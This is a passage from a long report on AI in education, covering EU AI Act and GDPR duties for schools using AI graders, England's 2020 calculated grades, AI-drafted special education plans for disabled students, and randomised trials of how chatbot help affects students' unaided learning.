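The school's first duty is to follow the provider's instructions. If the provider tested the grader only on typed essays in Spanish, the school should not use it for handwritten essays in Catalan. The school must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A history teacher who may change any mark without asking permission would meet the requirement for authority. The Act sets no minimum time per essay, but a school that allows her one minute would struggle to show that it had supported her properly.

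The school must keep the software's automatic records for at least six months, insofar as it controls them. It would be wise to keep the records for a final grade until every appeal deadline has passed. The school must also monitor how the grader performs. If it has reason to think the grader poses a risk to students' rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the national supervisory authority.

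Because the school is a public body, it must register its use of the grader in the EU database and, before first using it, assess its effect on fundamental rights. The assessment covers which students the grader will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and how students can complain. The school can refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating what it covers, and it sends the results of the rights assessment to the authority.

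The school must tell students that it uses high-risk AI to make or assist decisions about them. If a mark significantly affects a student and she believes it has harmed her fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. For an essay marked 11 out of 20, the school might explain that the software suggested 11 because the essay used evidence poorly, and that the teacher read the essay and agreed. A printout of the software's comment would not be enough, because it leaves out what the teacher did.

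The student can also complain to the supervisory authority, which can act against the school or the provider, although each country decides how far the authority can fine public bodies. The Act does not entitle her to a new mark, so she would have to seek one under her country's appeal rules. The Act therefore covers the duty to explain much better than the duty to correct.

### If the school adapts a chatbot instead

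The school might try to save money by giving its marking criteria and some sample essays to a general chatbot. This could make the school a provider as well as a deployer. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The school would then itself have to produce the technical documentation, test the system's accuracy and certify it, which few schools could do. Swanson, the engineering teacher who built a grading tool, might have faced the same duties in the EU.

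The European Union strengthened the chatbot company's duty to help in such cases. The company must supply documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give technical access for testing. But it does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A school that ignores this condition still has the provider's duties, but has no right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

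The law is less clear about a teacher who pastes essays into a chatbot without the school's knowledge. She is acting in her professional role, so the exemption for personal use does not cover her, but it is debatable whether a few typed instructions change the chatbot's intended purpose. A school can avoid the question by stating which tools staff may use for marks that count.

### When a teacher's approval is not enough

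Students in the EU already have some protection under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A mark that decides a university place would very likely be significant enough, but a mark in a weekly quiz would not.

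An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. A public school would probably need a law, because students can hardly refuse consent freely when the school controls their grades. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

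Much depends on the word "solely". In December 2023 the Court of Justice considered it in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and how scoring worked in general, but not which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions.

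The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the referring German court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant would have had nobody to ask how SCHUFA had calculated the score, because the bank did not know.

The ruling is hard to apply directly to a school because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, while a marking company normally processes essays on the school's behalf, so the school already has to answer for the result. The court also did not say how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. European data protection authorities have advised that the person reviewing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and that token involvement is not enough. In 2023 an Amsterdam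 appeals court applied a similar test to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts and found the human involvement little more than symbolic.

If a teacher given 120 suggested marks for a final exam reads every essay against the criteria and changes four marks, the decisions are hers. If she clicks "approve all" without opening an essay, her involvement is a token gesture, and Article 22 should apply even though the gradebook shows her name. The case is harder if she spends a minute on each essay and changes nothing. SCHUFA supports treating the software's mark as the decision if it settles the result almost every time, but she would also have little to change if the software graded very well.

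An approval rate therefore cannot settle the legal question of whether teachers make the decisions, or show whether they catch errors. Better evidence would be how long the teacher spent on each essay and whether she corrected wrong marks that the school had planted. With such evidence, a school can show that its teachers make the decisions, which a court may reasonably doubt if the school has only a list of approvals.

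Secrecy is a weaker defence where Article 22 applies than it was in Houston. In a 2025 case involving the Austrian branch of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a company actually used their data to reach a result. A company that claims trade secrets must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

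### England's calculated grades in 2020

England had already seen how the public responded to grades set by a formula. When the pandemic forced the government to cancel the summer 2020 exams, schools submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, feared that teachers' grades would be too generous, and ministers had told it to keep results broadly in line with earlier years.

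For most A-level classes, Ofqual's model started from the school's results in that subject over the previous three years. It adjusted them for differences between the earlier exam results of current and former students, then assigned the resulting grades to students in rank order. If the model produced two A grades for a class of 20, the third-ranked student got a B at best, even if her teacher was sure she deserved an A, and nobody looked at her work to decide this. In very small classes the teachers' grades stood, which favoured private schools because they have more such classes.

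When students received their results on 13 August, the model had lowered 39.1% of teachers' A-level grades, including 3.5% by two grades or more. Four days later, after protests, the government and Ofqual let students keep the teacher's grade unless the calculated one was higher. Ofqual had been right that teachers' grades would be generous. About 38% of final A-level grades were A or A*, compared with about 25% in 2019.

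Officials faced greater consequences for the episode than the minister whose policy the model was used to carry out. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned, and the prime minister removed the education department's top official, Jonathan Slater. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, apologised but kept his job for another year.

Ofqual maintained at the time that the grades were not automated decisions, because teachers had supplied the rankings and exam board staff were involved. The later SCHUFA ruling makes that position look doubtful, since the model usually determined the grade once teachers had submitted their rankings, but the ruling does not bind British courts. A 2025 act also relaxed the UK's version of Article 22. The act allows automated decisions more widely, with a right to contest them, but treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully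 involved.

### Why AI cannot be England's only marker

Ofqual told exam bodies in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker breaks its rules, according to Tes' *Exams*. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that this is because Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person" who uses criteria to judge a student's attainment. Software cannot meet that definition however accurate it becomes. Gateway Qualifications, an awarding body, applies the rule to work marked by schools and colleges as well as to its own marking.

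In January 2026, Ofqual (2026) restated the rule and called AI "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. Ofqual sees more promise in using AI to check the quality of human marking and to train markers. Texas's current system would break this rule, because its engine alone determines the score of about six in ten essays.

The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the largest exam boards, takes the same position on coursework that teachers mark. Its 2025 guidance lets teachers use AI to help, but the teacher must review the whole piece of work, decide the mark and remain responsible for it. This rule is clearer than a ban on AI as the sole marker, which does not specify how much of the judgement a person must make.

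England's policy is moving towards wider use of AI. In July 2026 Ofqual updated the approach it first set out in Ofqual (2024). In its summary of the update, Ofqual now promises to support innovation and growth in the sector and announces no change to the marking rule. The e-Assessment Association welcomed the update in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* and argued that the task now is to build the evidence and governance for using AI at scale.

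Ofqual takes a similar view of suspected cheating. It advises awarding bodies to treat detection tool results as evidence, but not as proof on their own, according to Digital Watch's *England’s Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications*. Adelphi's handling of Orion Newby's essay would have been hard to reconcile with that advice.

### State laws in the United States

The United States has no equivalent federal law, and the most relevant state rules do not apply until 1 January 2027. Colorado repealed its 2024 AI act before it took effect and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that covers important decisions in education and other fields. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that organisations will have to give notice when AI materially influences such a decision. After an adverse outcome, they must explain the AI's role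 within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer review by a trained person who can overrule the system. People can have wrong personal data corrected, but they cannot use this right to change a score. National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* adds that they cannot sue under the new duties. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that a federal court order has put enforcement by the attorney general on hold. California's rules also cover education and start on the same date, but they belong to a privacy law for businesses, so they do not govern public schools directly. American students therefore still depend largely on constitutional rights, disability law and their institution's own procedures.

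### Are the EU's duties too heavy, or too easy to avoid?

The European Union gives a heavier compliance burden than expected as a reason for the July changes to the Act, and blames that burden partly on late technical standards. Providers that follow these standards can presume that they comply with the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). It would have been hard to expect a small marking company, let alone a school with its own chatbot, to comply by August 2026 without the standards. But postponing the deadline also leaves students without the Act's main protections for another 16 months.

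Other critics think the Act is too easy to avoid. In 2023 more than 100 civil-society organisations warned against letting providers decide whether their own products were high-risk. The final law still let providers decide, but required them to register exempt products and publish their reasons. Since July 2026 the register no longer has to include a summary of those reasons, although authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

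The Commission's examples also leave out some tools that have caused trouble in American schools. The Commission excludes plagiarism checks on homework because students do that work unsupervised, and the same reasoning would probably exclude the AI detector in Newby's case. Yet a false accusation over an essay can harm a student as much as one over an exam. Even during exams, the Commission would exempt software that confirms or rejects a human supervisor's suspicion of cheating, on the grounds that it improves work a human has already finished. But a supervisor who is unsure about a student may make an accusation only because the software confirmed the suspicion.

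The draft's treatment of lesson software is harder to reconcile with the law. Annex III expressly includes evaluations that steer a student's learning, but the European Commission excludes programs that adjust difficulty to a student's performance, because they generally do not make final decisions about a student's path. The Commission does treat software that selects a student's next course or training module as high-risk, so Alpha's software, which decides when a child has mastered a topic and what comes next, could fall into either category. If the final guidelines keep the exclusion, a provider could sell such software to European schools without the duties on accuracy, records and oversight that apply to grading software.

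## AI-drafted education plans for students with disabilities

US disability law gives parents more say in planning a disabled child's support than they have in most school decisions. A team that includes the parents must write an individualized education program (IEP), a legally binding plan of goals and support, for each of the more than 8 million students in special education. In 2024–25, more than half of special education teachers used AI to help with IEPs or similar plans.

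### What the law requires

Bateman recalls in *An Algorithm Can't Know a Child* that before 1975 American schools excluded some disabled children entirely and taught many others very little. A law Congress passed that year, now called the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA), entitles disabled children to a free appropriate public education. An individualized education program (IEP) describes what the child can do now, sets measurable goals for the year and explains how the school will measure progress. It also lists special teaching, services such as speech therapy, and accommodations such as extra time on tests.

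The team must include the parents, a special education teacher, usually a regular classroom teacher, a district representative who knows what the district can provide, and someone who can interpret the child's test results. The student attends when appropriate. Students who need accommodations but no special teaching can have a "504 plan", named after Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which bans disability discrimination. That ban also protects university students, who do not have IEPs.

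In *Endrew F. v. Douglas County School District* (2017), the parents of an autistic boy in Colorado objected that his school repeated much the same goals each year. The lower courts had required a plan to provide only slightly more than a trivial benefit. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that test and held that a plan must aim for "progress appropriate in light of the child's circumstances". It added that courts can expect schools to give a "cogent and responsive explanation" for their decisions. A team that adopts an AI draft must therefore be able to explain why each goal suits the child.

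The district is legally responsible for the plan, even if AI drafted it. Parents who disagree with the plan can request a hearing before an independent officer, who can order the district to provide extra teaching. In most states, the side that requests the hearing has to prove its case, so parents who request one need to know how the team arrived at a goal.

### How teachers use AI for the plans

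The most detailed national figures come from Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hand in Hand*, a report by a nonprofit organisation that surveyed 275 licensed special education teachers in 2025:

| Use of AI for IEPs or 504 plans, 2024–25 | Teachers |
|---|---|
| Any use | 57% |
| Finding trends in a student's progress to help set goals | 31% |
| Summarising plans | 30% |
| Choosing accommodations | 28% |
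| Writing only the narrative part | 21% |
| Writing a whole plan | 15% |

The 15%, up from 8% a year earlier, represents about 41 teachers, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 11% to 19%. The figure also doesn't measure how much these teachers edited the plans afterwards. Overall use rose from 39% to 57%, but the Center changed that question's wording between surveys, which may explain part of the rise. Later articles, including NPR's *Overworked and understaffed* (2026), still rely on the 2025 survey.

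The school district in Mesquite, Texas, uses AI for the more limited kind of help. Its tool gathers data from the district's systems and flags patterns such as falling attendance and parts of the plan that a teacher has left blank, but it does not choose the child's support. Peetz Stephens (2026), in *How AI Tools Halved This District’s IEP Prep Time*, reports that preparing a plan used to take up to three hours and now takes about 45 minutes. Both figures are teachers' own estimates, and the first is a maximum while the second is a typical time, so the average saving is probably smaller than the difference between them.

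AI can also help with the records behind the plans. NASET's *Special Educator e-Journal* (2026), from an association of special education teachers, describes administrators who used AI to combine case managers' records on hundreds of students in three days instead of three months. But a summary can omit the one line that explains a child's behaviour, such as a note that his outbursts stopped when he moved away from a noisy fan.

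Developers at a 2024 Stanford event proposed tools to translate plans for parents, simplify their language and transcribe meetings (Blad, 2025, *Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns*). Translation could let many more parents take part. However, a mother who reads only the Spanish version cannot tell if "up to 30 minutes" of speech therapy has become "30 minutes", so someone who knows both languages needs to check the translation.

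Georgia tells educators not to use AI for "high stakes" purposes such as individualized education programs (IEPs). But in *AI And Writing IEPs*, Wisconsin's school administrators' association (AWSA) accepts AI as an initial drafting aid and leaves the decision to each district.

### Do teachers write better goals with AI?

Two randomised trials found that AI helps teachers write better goals for individualised education programs (IEPs), at least on a standard rating scale. The scale has ten yes-or-no questions about a goal, such as whether the skill is useful in daily life and whether staff can measure it. In Rakap's *Chatting With GPT*, 22 novice teachers wrote goals for five children with autism. Those who used ChatGPT wrote higher-rated goals in less time, whether or not they had been trained in writing IEPs.

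Rakap and Balikci (2024), in *Enhancing IEP Goal Development for Preschoolers with Autism*, repeated the comparison with 30 teachers. The 15 who used ChatGPT scored between 9.1 and 10 out of 10, and the other 15 scored between 5.5 and 9.2, according to Government Technology's *AI for IEPs*. More of the ChatGPT group's goals, as a share of its total, covered communication, social skills and self-care, while the other group focused more on behaviour and preparation for academic work. Both groups received written advice on good goals, but the ChatGPT group also got a handout on using the chatbot, which may have contributed to the difference.

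Experienced teachers seem to gain less. Danielle Waterfield, Olivia Coleman and their colleagues asked 56 special educators in 22 US states to write goals, first on their own and then with ChatGPT. Edutopia's *Staying Human While Using AI for IEPs* (2026) reports no statistically significant difference in quality on six dimensions, including clarity and measurability. That does not prove the goals were equally good. Because the teachers wrote their own goals first, they had also already thought about the student before using ChatGPT.

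NASET's review of such studies concludes that AI helps inexperienced teachers most, but these teachers are also the least likely to recognise when a polished goal does not suit the child. All three studies assessed the written goals and did not measure whether children made more progress with them. A goal can earn full marks on the rating scale even if the team has misunderstood what the child needs.

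### What two commercial generators produced

*Schools Using AI Large Language Models to Meet Special Needs of Students* (2025), from Georgetown University's Foo Law Lab, describes tests of MagicSchool and Playground IEP, two products that can turn a short description of a student into a full plan. The lab used the public demonstration versions, so the current products may behave differently.

Testers got a different plan each time they entered the same description. For a 10-year-old Jewish student with ADHD, one plan offered a quiet space for prayer, while another prescribed a monthly cultural and religious discussion group. When a tester left out the grade and topic, the Playground IEP software assumed that the student was in fifth grade and needed help with self-regulation.

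MagicSchool's plan for an autistic boy listed strengths in technology and science, but its plan for a girl with an otherwise identical description did not. The lab sees this as gender stereotyping. A single pair is weak evidence of stereotyping, because two plans for the same boy would also have differed. A better test would be to generate perhaps a hundred plans for each child and count how often science appears.

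Nearly all the plans set the standard for success at 80%, whatever the skill. Teachers overused that figure long before chatbots, and they copied much else from one plan to another. Stacy Hawthorne, a former teacher, told Government Technology that her son's plan once contained another boy's name several times because the teacher had more than 35 plans to write. It is therefore fair to compare AI drafts with the plans overworked teachers actually write, which are sometimes worse than a good AI draft.

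### From a generic goal to one child's goal

Suppose that Maya, a nine-year-old with dyslexia, needs a reading goal. Her teacher gives a chatbot only her grade and diagnosis, and gets this:

> By the end of the year, the student will improve reading fluency with 80% accuracy.

At 80% accuracy Maya would misread one word in five, too many to follow a story. The goal also has no starting point. In October the teacher timed Maya at 58 correct words a minute on a grade 3 text. If she gains one word a week over the remaining 30 weeks of school, she will reach 88:

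> By May, Maya will read an unfamiliar grade 3 text aloud at 88 correct words a minute, with at least 95% accuracy, in three of four weekly checks.

Anyone can now check whether Maya has met the goal, but the same goal would suit any child who reads 58 words a minute. At the meeting, Maya's mother says Maya reads football reports to her brother quite fluently but freezes when she sees a timer. Her classroom teacher has noticed that Maya skips long words when classmates can hear her. Maya wants to read the instructions for science experiments herself instead of relying on her partner.

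The October test used a visible timer, so 58 was probably too low. The teacher tests her again with the timer hidden, and Maya reads 70 words. The same rate of progress now gives a target of 100:

> By May, Maya will read unfamiliar grade 3 science instructions aloud to an adult she knows, with no visible timer, at 100 correct words a minute and at least 95% accuracy, in three of four weekly checks. She will attempt long words instead of skipping them.

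A chatbot could have written this version only if someone had typed in the facts, which it could not have discovered itself. The second goal looked just as professional, but its target would have required little of Maya for much of the year. Some schools already divide the work roughly this way. In Missouri's Park Hill district, AI supplies a measurable goal and teachers add the details about the child, which saves up to 30 minutes per plan, according to Education Week (2024).

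### Keeping the child's details private

An individualized education program (IEP) can contain diagnoses, test scores and family circumstances. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) lets schools share some student records with contractors under certain conditions. Whether the school has an agreement with the AI vendor therefore matters, Ariana Aboulafia, who leads the Center for Democracy and Technology's work on disability rights in technology, explains in Government Technology's *AI Gains Ground in Special Ed, Raising Legal and Ethical Concerns*. A teacher who uses an ordinary ChatGPT account is not covered by such an agreement. K-12 Dive reports that the chatbot company can collect and probably store whatever she types.

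Leaving out a student's name helps protect privacy but may not be enough. Casey Celeste, a special education teacher interviewed by Edutopia, gives ChatGPT everything she knows about a child except the name. A more complete description produces a better draft but also makes the child easier to identify. For example, a district may have only one deaf seventh-grader who recently arrived from Guatemala. James Basham, a special education professor at the University of Kansas, told Peetz Stephens that general descriptions of skills and difficulties are more useful to the AI than a name or race, and that including a name or race makes biased output more likely.

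### Who speaks before the draft is finished

Teachers may bring a draft to an IEP meeting, but the school must not settle the outcome in advance. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled against a Tennessee district that had in effect decided how an autistic boy would be taught before meeting with his parents. A complete, fluent draft could also in effect settle the outcome early, even if nobody intends it. If Maya's parents receive twelve polished pages at the start of a 45-minute meeting, they may hesitate to mention the timer, and the teacher may be reluctant to reopen a section that looks finished.

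The Greek marking experiment suggests that people often adjust too little from a number they have already seen. The studies of IEP goals did not include parents, so they could not measure this effect. A team could reduce the risk by asking the parents and student for their observations before anyone generates a draft. Foo Law Lab suggests that the software produce only brief bullet points, so that a qualified person has to think through and write out each suggestion.

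The Center for Democracy & Technology recommends telling parents in writing about any use of AI, ideally before the meeting. Coleman and Waterfield also recommend that teachers mark which passages AI wrote and keep a record of their edits. That record would help the school give the explanation that *Endrew F.* calls for, and would show parents which parts the teacher had reconsidered.

Parents use AI too, and a technical assistance centre has published advice for them on using it in disagreements with schools (Arundel, 2026, *What is AI's role in the special education dispute resolution process?*). One risk is that AI can invent court decisions. In a Utah case that NASET describes, a family's lawyer relied on such decisions to argue for claims more than two years old. In May 2026 the judge dismissed those claims and ordered the lawyer to pay the school district $7,000.

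### When students with disabilities use AI themselves

A student with dyslexia who listens to a history chapter can learn the history, but she doesn't necessarily become a better reader. Assistive technology has always involved this difference between gaining access to a task and learning a skill, and an IEP should specify which one a tool is for. For example, she might use an audio version in history and read without help in her weekly reading check.

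The best evidence on reading concerns text-to-speech software, which long predates chatbots. Wood, Moxley and colleagues (2018) combined studies of students with reading difficulties in *Does Use of Text-to-Speech and Related Read-Aloud Tools Improve Reading Comprehension for Students With Reading Disabilities?* Comprehension improved by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 64th percentile. This is a gain in access to the text, because the students had it read to them.

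*Effect of Wearable Digital Intervention for Improving Socialization in Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Voss, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of smart glasses that use AI to recognise facial expressions and give the child cues about them. The trial randomly assigned 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12 either to their usual therapy or to the same therapy plus the glasses. After six weeks of use at home, the children with glasses had gained 4.58 points more than the others on a standard scale of social behaviour. Parents did the ratings and knew which children had the glasses, which may have inflated the gain.

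AI can describe a photograph or a room to a blind person. In *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications for Blind and Low Vision People* (Gonzalez Penuela, Collins and colleagues, 2024), 16 blind and low-vision people used an app that does this for two weeks and rated their satisfaction with the descriptions at 2.76 out of 5 on average. Models have improved greatly since then, but a blind student still cannot easily check whether the software has described a graph correctly.

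With speech devices, it can be hard to separate giving students a way to communicate from supplying what they say. *Integrating AI-Enhanced AAC into the IEP*, an article by a practitioner, describes Julieta, who communicates by selecting single words or spelling on a device. This is so slow and tiring that she often has to answer yes-or-no questions about ideas her assistants supply. For an English assignment on Edgar Allan Poe, the practitioner offered a student six AI-written statements about Poe's style, and the student chose one containing the word "macabre".

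Choosing among six statements lets a student express more than answering "yes" or "no" does, but all six ideas came from the AI. Letting her reject them all, change a word or give a reason in her own way would be more informative. A single account like this can show what is possible, but not how often it works.

None of the three studies with numerical results measured critical thinking or what students could express after the tool was removed. Research on either question seems scarce. To measure a lasting gain, researchers would have to test students again without the AI, as some trials of the general student population have. For a student who will always need a speech device, a fairer test would keep the device and remove only the suggested ideas.

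The wider evidence is also weak. Educating All Learners Alliance's *Prioritizing Students with Disabilities in AI Policy* (2026) cites a 2025 review of 11 AI interventions for learning disabilities. The reviewers rated none at low risk of bias and about 30% at high or serious risk, which means that flaws in study design could have distorted every result.

### What disabled students and their advocates think

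In the Center's survey, 63% of the 394 students with an IEP or 504 plan and 64% of parents of such students thought it was a good idea for teachers to use AI to help develop the plans. The question was about help with "developing or informing" plans, so these figures do not measure support for letting AI write a whole plan.

The same students were more worried than their classmates about some effects of AI:

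| View or use | With an IEP or 504 plan | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about student privacy | 60% | 42% |
| Feel less connected to their teacher when using AI in class | 57% | 46% |
| Have conversations with AI at least weekly | 50% | 30% |

They were also more likely to worry that an AI tool would treat them unfairly. That worry is reasonable, because some neurodivergent students have been falsely accused over their writing, and Texas failed to analyse its essay scoring separately for students with disabilities. Their frequent use of AI does not show that it helps them learn, since some of the conversations were personal. Some students may find a chatbot easier to approach than a busy teacher, while others may turn to it because they lack human support.

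In a 2024 survey for the Special Olympics, parents of children with intellectual and developmental disabilities hoped that AI would make classrooms more inclusive but feared that it would reduce human contact, according to Education Week (2024). The survey covered the expectations of 500 parents and 200 teachers and did not measure what the children learned.

CAST, which campaigns for accessible teaching materials, and an association of school technology leaders argue that most AI developers do not start from disabled students' needs (Langreo, 2024). Aboulafia wants developers to include disabled people in design and to audit products before schools use them, and believes this could also improve the products for everyone else.

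## What AI help does to students' own reasoning

A student who uses AI may hand in better work without being able to do any more on her own. To study how the help affects her reasoning, researchers have to measure three things separately. The first is how well she does while the AI is available, for example on algebra exercises with a chatbot open. The second is how well she does later on similar exercises without the chatbot. The third is critical thinking, which tests measure by asking students whether an argument's conclusion follows from the evidence, what the argument assumes and what else could explain the facts. One question might be whether a school's chatbot caused the higher marks of the students who use it. A good answer would point out that stronger students may use it more.

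A student who uses AI can do better on one measurement and worse on another. The main worry is cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool. Offloading is often sensible. A student who uses a calculator for long division in a physics problem loses little, because the lesson is about physics. Offloading does harm when she hands over the work that would have taught her something.

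### What trials find when students are tested without AI

The most useful summary comes from Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They pooled 14 randomised trials with students and left out any trial that allowed AI in the final test or had no group without AI. Students who had AI help while learning scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on average (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29), enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. So AI help does not generally make students worse at their subject, but the results of individual trials differ a great deal:

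| Trial | Students | AI help while learning | Unaided test, compared with no AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, mathematics | 1,423 | Google's Guided Learning in half of lessons for eight weeks | +0.26 |
| Turkey, mathematics | 839 | Plain chatbot | −0.19 |
| | | Tutor that gives hints | −0.01 |
| Nigeria, English | 759 | Chatbot in teacher-guided sessions | +0.21 to +0.24 |
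| Nottingham, Esperanto | 572 | ChatGPT | +0.04 |
| | | ChatGPT with written advice on using it to learn | −0.12 |
| Munich, programming | 275 | ChatGPT | −0.01 |
| | | Tutor that guides students step by step | −0.07 |

The Sierra Leone trial is probably the strongest evidence of a benefit in ordinary schools. The researchers registered it in advance, randomised 48 classrooms and tested the students after eight weeks, although Google's LearnLM team was testing Google's own product. The Nigerian sessions took place after school, so part of the gain there may come from extra time on English.

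The average may also be somewhat too high, because small trials that find large effects are easier to publish than those that find nothing. Three of the four trials in medicine and dentistry had between 70 and 187 participants and found gains of 0.40 to 0.67 standard deviations.

### The Turkish mathematics experiment

The best-known evidence of harm comes from an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) compared students who used a plain chatbot, a tutor version of the same chatbot, or no AI.

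Each class had four 90-minute sessions on topics it had already covered. The teacher first reviewed the topic on the board. Students then practised on a set of problems, and finally took a closed-book exam with very similar problems and no laptops. Only the practice period differed between the groups. One group had textbooks and notes, and the other two also had a laptop with one of the chatbots. The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the results, shown here as scores out of 100:

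| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Tutor with hints | 65 | 32 |

These scores are the no-AI group's averages plus each chatbot's estimated effect, adjusted for earlier grades and other factors. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 5 points out of 100 (95% interval roughly 1 to 10). The tutor raised practice scores by 127% but left exam scores almost unchanged. Anyone who saw only the practice scores would have thought that both chatbots worked.

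The guardrails were instructions that students could not see. One exercise asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The plain chatbot was given the problem and told to tutor the student and follow her requests, so it usually gave the answer if she asked for it. The tutor was also given the solution, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and told never to reveal it. It had to ask what the student had tried, then start with what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines. Teachers had also listed likely mistakes. If she gave the slope as 2 instead of 2/3, the tutor was to warn her that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope.

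The guardrails gave the tutor the right answers and also made students do more of the work. Students sent it more messages and spent 13% more time with it. With the plain chatbot, most conversations included a request for the answer or a copy of the question. The experiment cannot fully separate the effects of the two changes, but it provides some evidence that students copied the plain chatbot's reasoning without absorbing it. When the chatbot made errors of logic on a practice problem, students' practice scores fell, but there was no detectable effect on their scores on the matching exam problem. If students had absorbed the faulty reasoning, their exam scores should have fallen too.

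The chatbot ran on GPT-4, which is now more than three years old, and it answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. Current models would get almost all of them right, which would raise the practice scores. But a student who copies a correct solution has still not practised, and a more reliable chatbot gives her less reason to check its answers. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, an analysis of pooled studies, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used older models and those that used newer ones.

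The practice problems counted towards grades, which gave students a good reason to ask for answers, as graded homework does. Students with the plain chatbot did not realise they had learned less than the others, and those with the tutor believed they had done better in the exam when they had not.

### Why a Harvard tutor produced gains

A trial at Harvard, also in autumn 2023, had a much better result. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025), half of the 194 physics students studied surface tension with a purpose-built AI tutor and fluid flow in class, and the other half did the reverse. Students learned more in less time with the tutor. The class was a demanding comparison because students there worked on problems together and got feedback from experienced teachers.

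The tutor gave short replies and took students through a problem one step at a time. According to KQED, a California broadcaster, the tutor was instructed to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. Kestin also gave it the feedback notes he had prepared for the class.

Like Harvard's tutor, the Turkish tutor withheld answers and had the teachers' solutions, but its students gained nothing, so these guardrails do not guarantee that students learn more. Alp Sungu, who co-wrote the Turkish study, told Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, that his team had tested a single tool with fairly simple instructions. A more carefully built tutor might have done better. The Harvard study had no group using a plain chatbot, so how much its guardrails contributed is also unclear.

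The AI also served different purposes. In Turkey it took over part of students' practice on a topic they had already met, while at Harvard it replaced a first lesson on a new topic, when students need explanations more than repetition. Some of the Harvard gain may come from letting students work at their own pace, which a class doesn't allow but a good online course without AI could. Harvard students who have chosen physics also probably need less pressure to think than fifteen-year-olds with a graded worksheet.

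The Harvard researchers suggested using the tutor for introductory material so that teachers could spend class time on "higher-order skills", such as advanced problem-solving and group projects (Harvard Gazette, *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled*, 2024). They did not present the tutor as a way to teach advanced reasoning.

### Asking for answers or for explanations

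Students can use the same chatbot in very different ways. Contractor and Reyes ran an experiment with 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont in spring 2025. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Half of them, chosen at random, could use ordinary ChatGPT. Everyone then took a test without AI, and came back about a week later to take another test and write another essay, again without AI.

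Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they scored 3.9 points higher than the others, who averaged 50.0%. The first gain may be overstated, because students with AI broke the rules more often during the test. Leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, but that gain is statistically less certain (p = 0.068).

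The conversation logs suggest why this plain chatbot helped when the Turkish one did harm. Of the students who used it, 61% only asked for things like explanations or feedback, and 9% only had it do the writing. The second group's first essays were much better than those of students without AI, by 1.5 standard deviations, but a week later that advantage was gone. This group had only about six students, and they chose how to use the AI themselves, so the pattern is only weak evidence.

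Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar pattern in larger experiments with US adults who were paid to take part online. In the second of three experiments, 585 people worked through fraction problems, and a randomly chosen half had help from GPT-5, which already had the solutions. The software then removed the AI without warning. On three final problems, those who had used AI solved 71% and the others 77%. The AI group also skipped more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in skipping was clearer in the first experiment, although a flaw in how the researchers excluded participants may have exaggerated it. The researchers also report lower unaided performance and more giving up in reading comprehension.

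In the second experiment, participants who said they mainly got answers from the AI solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Some of this gap may be due to differences that existed before the experiment. The few people who had access to the AI but said they never used it solved 89%, far more than the group that had no access. Not using the AI cannot explain that difference, because the group without access didn't use it either. The non-users were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with, even though the three easy problems at the start had not shown it.

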